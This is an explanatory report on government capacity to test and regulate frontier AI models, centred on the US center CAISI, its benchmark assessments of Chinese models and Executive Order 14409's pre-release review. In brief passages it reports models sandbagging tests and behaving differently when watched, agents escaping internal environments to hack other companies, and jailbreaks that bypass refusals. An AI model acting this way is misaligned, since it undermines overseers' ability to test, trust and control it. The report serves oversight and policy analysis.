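# Can governments judge frontier AI models and hold their developers to rules?

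## What a regulator needs in order to judge a frontier model and enforce a rule

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, called developers here and "providers" in EU law, train these models and decide when to release them. Governments began setting up bodies to test frontier models in 2023. The EU's obligations for developers took effect in August 2025, and California and New York had each passed an act by the end of that year. Whether public bodies can judge these models and enforce the rules depends on practical matters, such as how many of their staff can run a test and what happens when a company declines to answer a regulator's letter.

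The word "frontier" is hard to define in a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This matches what people worry about, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it. Some rules instead use the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers now gain a lot of ability by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

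### From training to release

Developers build a frontier model in overlapping stages. They collect and filter enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from that data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on selected examples and rewarding good answers, and they keep testing it until the results look right. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters, or the tools that let it work as an agent, a system that carries out many steps on a computer with little supervision. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

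A company's own staff use a model before customers do, and sometimes the company never releases it. Unlike customer use, this internal use can involve "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, permission to write to the company's experimental code, and the ability to launch new training runs (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

A rule that applies only from the day of release takes effect after some risks have already emerged. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has accordingly shifted its attention to development, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)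 describes risks that now emerge at that stage.

### Why abilities have to be found by testing

A frontier model has no equivalent of the drawings from which an engineer can calculate roughly what load a bridge will bear. It consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which the training process sets, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input produced a given output. The training goal is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and nobody can tell whether a model will be good at writing malware from knowing that it was rewarded for predicting the next word.

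A regulator needs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse, or filters that block certain questions and answers. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and adapt as they go, which can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. Researchers have got past refusal training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

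A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the tester tried to elicit its full ability. Elicitation can involve better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time, and it can reverse a result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with better elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability result is a lower bound. If a developer reports that a model could not do a task, it means the model did not do it with that setup and budget, and someone else may get more out of it later.

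Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training tasks have come to resemble benchmarks, so a model may do better on the test than in messy real work. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs to know the most that a determined user could achieve, rather than the average score. Finding that out takes a few long, expensive attempts with people on hand to clear obstacles. Models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behavior in a test harder to trust. Regulators need specialists to carry out and interpret this kind of testing.

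### The chain of tasks

A rule about frontier models works only if somebody can find out which models exist, get access to them, test them, judge the evidence the developer offers, notice a breach, and compel a change.

A hypothetical case shows how the tasks depend on each other. A law bars developers from using or releasing any model able to take over a hospital's computer network unless the model's safeguards withstand attack. A company called Tarnwick has trained such a model.

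A regulator first needs to know that a model exists, which it may not if Tarnwick uses the model only in-house and tells nobody. It then needs a version that does not refuse hacking requests, because testers who have only the finished chat product cannot tell refusal from inability. It also needs skilled testers with enough time and tools, since testers with four days and no tools may miss an ability and give the model a low score. If testers do find the ability, Tarnwick may send an eighty-page argument that its filters catch every such attempt, and the regulator needs staff who can spot the flaw in it. If Tarnwick then tightens the filters, someone outside the company needs to keep watching, because an update a month later could loosen them again. Finally, the regulator needs enforcement powers, because Tarnwick may ignore an agency that can only express concern.

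In each version the other five tasks might have gone perfectly well.

Evidence for the fourth task often comes in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define a threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. The developer also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

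A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, then assesses and enforces. Kwon and Casper find the first step the most fragile. If a company never releases a model, the regulator needs facts from the company (how much computing the model used, what it can do) to show that the law applies, but has no power to demand them until it has shown this. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, is more worried about the end of the process, because researchers have built many tools for finding dangerous abilities but much less to ensure that a finding reaches someone who acts on it in time.

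Governments seem to find it easier to found an agency than to equip it to judge models and enforce rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation, verification or accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents. The assessment used only public information, so it may miss work that governments don't disclose.

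### Evaluator, regulator, auditor

Three different jobs hide behind the phrase "government oversight of AI", and one of them need not belong to government at all.

An evaluator tests models and advises. AISI, the clearest example, describes itself as a research organisation within a UK government department, working to inform governments. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that AISI was not a regulator, that it meant its results as early warnings rather than stamps of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers still decided whether to release their models. In October 2026, AISI still said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. An evaluator may also have to choose which models to test. In its early *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI acknowledged that it could not test every released model and said that it selected models by estimated risk.

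Depending on the law, a regulator can compel a company to hand over documents, pay a fine, or change or withdraw a product. An auditor, which may be a private firm, checks a company against a stated standard and reports whether it complies. Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing of developers, but they say it complements regulation and cannot replace it, because an audit is of little use without a meaningful standard and a strong reason to comply. They also rate the depth of audits on four levels. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

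An evaluator with no enforcement powers can still do some good. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by AISI and by CAISI, the US federal testing center, revealed safety problems that developers voluntarily fixed before release. A regulator without testers can penalise a company for filing nothing, but will struggle to show that a filing is wrong.

### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

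The developer holds the model, the logs of its use, and the records of what went wrong, and employs most of the people who could explain them. Economists call this information asymmetry. It is worse than in many industries because outsiders cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it would cost to rebuild a model to check it, and because the public may never have seen the most capable models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers have trade secrets to protect and a detailed account of a safeguard can help people break it.

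The easiest way for a regulator to learn about a model is to read what its developer publishes. But Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a proposal from April 2026, would extend disclosure to the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models in internal use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that once a model adjusts its behavior under test, even full access to its weights and training logs is not enough to establish how it will behave elsewhere. More generally, Rost hypothesizes from six cases that disclosure becomes less effective as models become more capable than their overseers.

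Voluntary access goes deeper, but on the company's terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and sees answers. Grey-box access includes some internal signals, and white-box access covers the weights, training data and documentation. Developers limit access partly because they fear theft or leaks, and every extra person with access does add some risk. But Mehta notes that outside testers, including national institutes, often get less access than a company's own red team. The company can also influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish.

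An official who can legally demand information doesn't need permission, but still has to know what to ask for and whom to ask. New York's law includes a register of large developers, which helps officials know whom to ask, though Kwon and Casper point out that it does not reveal which systems those companies run internally. Both New York and California require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Companies need not hand over the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to check that a summary is accurate.

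Regulators could send inspectors to check AI developers' systems directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and Kwon and Casper contrast this with how little AI rules require companies to disclose before release. But an AI model can change much faster than a reactor. Staff can retrain an internal model on company data, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants, in steps that each look minor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

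The remaining source of information is the developer's own staff. A whistleblower can reveal something no outsider would have thought to ask about, but must first recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career. Mandatory incident reports don't depend on anyone's courage, but they arrive after something has failed and contain little about normal operation, which a regulator would need to know about to spot trouble building up.

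These routes work better together, because an official can learn from a tip which document to demand, and a good tester can judge whether it makes sense. How much a particular body in Washington, London, Brussels or Sacramento can achieve depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who has the expertise? Running a hard test and finding the hole in a developer's argument take much the same people, and developers pay them far more than governments do.
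2. What access do they get? The finished product reveals much less than a version without safeguards, and neither reveals what the company runs internally.
3. How much time do they have? A hurried test produces a low score that proves little, and a slow one may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.
4. Can they report freely? A tester who needs the company's consent to publish, or its goodwill for the next test, has a reason to go easy.
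5. What can they compel? The answer may be documents, a repair, a delay or a withdrawal, and for some bodies it is nothing at all.

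## The US federal testing center: from AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

The main US federal office for judging frontier models is a small testing center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The center opened as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. CAISI here means the center under any of the three names. It tests models and gives advice, which developers do not have to follow.

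### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It depended on companies' goodwill from the start. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News, reports that leading developers promised the Biden administration they would share details of their models with the institute and follow federal guidelines on tests and transparency reports. OpenAI and Anthropic signed partnership agreements with the institute in 2024. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes a joint US and UK pre-release test of a model from that period, and the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco.

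The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from its name, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) described the renamed center as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons, which is a narrower focus than "AI safety". Its mandate is also wider than "AI safety" because it includes comparing US systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American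 technology. That last duty is advocacy, which is in tension with neutral testing.

CAISI continued testing, although many people expected it to drop testing altogether and promote the industry, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had earlier reported a likely pivot from safety to acceleration. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

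On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. The terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* cover tests before and after release, related research, and work in classified settings. Developers often provide versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

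As written, the agreements give the center good access, better than many outside testers get. But they are voluntary, so a developer can leave. Within weeks, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The announcement is also missing from NIST's list of the center's publications.

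Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order that directed the whole executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center's autumn renaming followed that order and seems to have changed little besides the name. NIST's 2025 sentence about the center's role appears almost word for word on the current page, with "SI" in place of "AI".

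### How CAISI tests a model

The most detailed recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run it on their own machines. CAISI ran it on servers it rented, using the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

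For comparison, it used three US models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US developers had switched off the filters around their models for the capability tests, but the models kept any refusal training they had. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
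|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
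| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the share of available milestones the model reached.

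The last two rows hardly separate the models, because all of them score close to the maximum. PortBench gives a clearer comparison. CAISI built it and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained on its tasks. GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, while the gap on the public software test was six points. Z.ai had placed its model, GLM-5.2, roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

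CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows much the same thing. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using nine benchmarks it had committed to before seeing any results. The estimates can differ even if DeepSeek's numbers are accurate, because a company chooses which tests to report. A small team with a private test can still correct the impression this leaves, which is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to judge these models.

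CAISI combines a model's many scores into one using item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, which lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests. It then scales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the DeepSeek evaluation, V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

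By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, which CAISI scores on a separate scale, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards show why one number is not enough. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing). But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack but did not state a malicious purpose. An official who saw only the first result would have overestimated the safeguards. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

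CAISI's tests had limits. It capped the computing budget for each task, and changing only the prompt format moved the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Speed is another constraint. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could have downloaded them. It was quicker with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. But working faster meant running fewer tests, and the overall cyber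 score was based on ExploitBench alone.

Even so, the two institutes got a useful result from testing Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The test was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the test was not equivalent to a real intrusion, but the institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once it had a way in.

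CAISI needed no permission to download GLM-5.2 or publish its findings. But it gets access to a closed US model before release only if the developer agrees, and the developer also decides whether to remove the safeguards. The models CAISI can examine most freely are therefore mostly Chinese, and by CAISI's measurements these are months behind the frontier.

### Ten million dollars, or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include temporary funding. Congress appropriates $10 million a year, the figure in the AP story. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it adds half of another $10 million that the center is spreading over two years. That extra money comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, and GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*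 (2024) announced it in July 2024. The center can't count on this money every year, because it is either a loan, as Transformer calls it, or a one-time grant, as Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports a much larger figure, at least $55 million, that Congress directed to AI in the 2026 fiscal year. That figure covers AI work across all of NIST, which includes CAISI.

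CAISI's regular appropriation has barely changed. Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to start the institute in fiscal 2024, and turned down a request from Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, for $10 million more. Since then, the number of developers with CAISI agreements has grown from two to five, and their models take longer to test.

The AP story puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios are consistent if AP used a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer used $15 million, since both then imply a UK budget between $80 million and $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

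The skill of CAISI's staff partly makes up for their small number. Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in the city, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Still, CAISI's smaller size compared with the British institute seems to affect its results. OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers choose what goes into those documents and CAISI may report its findings in private.

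Money alone would not solve CAISI's problems because, according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the administration issued its June 2026 order against them, but CAISI's findings apparently had little effect on the decision.

### Two directors in four months

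In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. The White House removed him after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Hiring from developers is one of the few ways a government can get people who know how frontier models work, and his removal is unlikely to encourage other candidates.

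Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but CyberScoop got no further details about why Fall was leaving. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since June 30, also became acting director of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not when AP published its story on November 8.

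An acting head can keep tests running but has a harder time arguing for money or standing up to a cabinet secretary over an unwelcome result. Raman also has the rest of NIST to manage.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate arrangement for the government to see models before release. Officials worried that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing internally and working with other agencies.

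Politicians from the president's own party objected. In a June 26 letter, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let CAISI publish as far as possible, partly because its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The AP story of November 8 goes further and says that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad if taken literally. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in mid-August.

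The center has also continued its general research. It has published guidance on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing. It has also issued a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it, and is accepting public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. Both documents use the center's new name, so they date from autumn 2026 at the earliest and may have appeared after the AP story.

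Some of CAISI's work reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which it developed with the center. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best models got roughly 67% right, and that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

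The list seems to contain no report devoted to an American developer's model. It appears to have had no full assessment of one since the joint test of 2024, so the June instruction did not end a regular series of such reports. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a handful, so the public was already seeing very little of what it learned about US models.

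The pause also did not cover every fact about those models. The July report on GLM-5.2 gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off, which CAISI needed for comparison. The report shows that Mythos Preview was far better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks on browser software, but not what CAISI thought of Anthropic's safeguards on Mythos Preview or whether it advised any changes.

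It is unclear whether officials lifted the pause for Chinese models in July or never meant it to apply to them. Most likely, CAISI is allowed to publish on foreign models and on testing methods, while its reviews of American models stay inside government. That would fit the stated concern about misuse. It would also suit American developers, because their government would publicly criticize their foreign competitors but not them.

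### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026, CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who asked AP for anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

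The optimists have a reasonable point about influence. According to Transformer, the people who mattered in the decisions on Anthropic's models were the Treasury secretary, the chief of staff and others whom the president listens to, while CAISI had only a minor part in the discussion. A tester that reports to the White House might at least get its results read before a decision. CAISI also belongs to an executive department, and the Commerce secretary could always give it instructions, so it has never had the independence of a court or a central bank.

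But the evidence so far favors the critics. White House officials have removed one director and, according to the Journal, halted a class of reports. By November, the expected benefits had not arrived, and the center still had its $10 million and no permanent head. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, even the administration's science director, Michael Kratsios, had told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

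The informality is itself a problem because an informal request leaves much less of a record than a formal order. If a formal order moved CAISI to the White House, Congress could ask who had approved or changed a report. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

### The bills in Congress

CAISI's duties have no basis in statute, so an administration can change or abolish them without asking Congress. Two House proposals would change that.

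The AI Security and Innovation Act is the more modest bill. The House science committee worked through its text in the last week of June 2026. The act would write CAISI's existing functions into law and raise the center's funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted much more, but a House rule stops bills of this kind from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the act CAISI could do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

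The act also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers and money. It could become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. They worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with telling a successful company that its model is dangerous. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. But a move would take time, and CAISI has already had a lot of disruption.

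Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI, close to what Obernolte thinks the center needs each year. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private organisations that check developers' models. Authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million separately.

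When Transformer described the two proposals in July, neither was law. Nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because one section would override state AI laws, so its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might make it easier to recruit people who want a stable job. As Transformer describes them, neither proposal would let CAISI force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release because of what its testers found.

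## The US pre-release review: thirty days and a classified test

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the federal government a second way to see frontier models before release, separate from CAISI's agreements. Officials paused CAISI's public reports while agencies carried out the order. Under the order, an intelligence agency decides which models need attention. The order deals mainly with the danger that models will help people break into computers.

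### What the order asks of agencies and developers

Much of the order concerns the defense of government networks, but Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers frontier models. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defense agency, CISA) had to create a test and a procedure. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department (through NIST). The order never mentions CAISI, which is part of NIST.

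The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "determination" could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, thinks the director has the final decision on models, which is probably what the drafters meant. Either way, the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

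The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

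The last part of section 3 bars using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order doesn't penalize a developer for declining to take part, or require one that gets a worrying result to change anything. But it doesn't limit agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used its own against two Anthropic models the same month.

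The order relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The order also leaves unclear who will do the technical work on the benchmark and with what resources.

### Thirty days before what?

Published summaries disagree about when the 30 days end. According to Fortune (2026), the government gets access before "broader release". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before models reach the public. The law firm Taft gives both versions in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The 30 days end at public release in its introduction, but at release to trusted partners in its detailed account.

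Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government therefore gets the model first, then trusted partners, then the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model a day after the partners or several months after.

Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer could offer the government a week and still be within the terms of the order.

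An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. According to Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be.

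A month is enough for a standard set of tests. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. At that pace, testers would have about a week left to discuss the results with the developer, wait for a fix and test it. The longer period would have left them more than two months for this work.

### GPT-5.6: a delay by request

The government asked for a restricted release before it had finished writing the review procedure. On June 25, Axios reported that the offices of the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos.

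OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies had access and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. It agreed this time because it expected this to be the surest route to a wide release.

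CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the public release. It followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed that the government had given permission for a release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases belong entirely to the companies. But Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Commerce Secretary Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

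The official was right about the order. But OpenAI's main rival had just lost two models to a Commerce Department directive, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Ropes & Gray had warned of a similar risk, that a voluntary arrangement tends to become an expected standard when many companies take part. Informal pressure got the government a delay within days, which a formal regulator might have struggled to do, but it also left OpenAI with no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

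The government published no findings, so it is unclear how much the extra testing achieved. OpenAI published some findings from its own tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in its safety framework. But the company added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, a limit that also applies to a classified benchmark.

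OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in A100 chips (an older Nvidia processor), on automated attempts to get past the model's safeguards. A government tester would need about 970 of those chips running day and night to match that in 30 days. Testers can learn a lot with less computing time, especially if the developer shares its results, but they would struggle to repeat the developer's search from scratch.

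### The August framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had no plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details.

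People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

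These precautions matter because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. But strict limits on access slow testing, and shared responsibility makes it less clear who should act on a bad result.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This makes the test more realistic, since the finished model has its final training and safeguards, but it also means the review starts late. By then the developer's staff may have used the model internally for months, and a serious repair would disrupt a planned launch.

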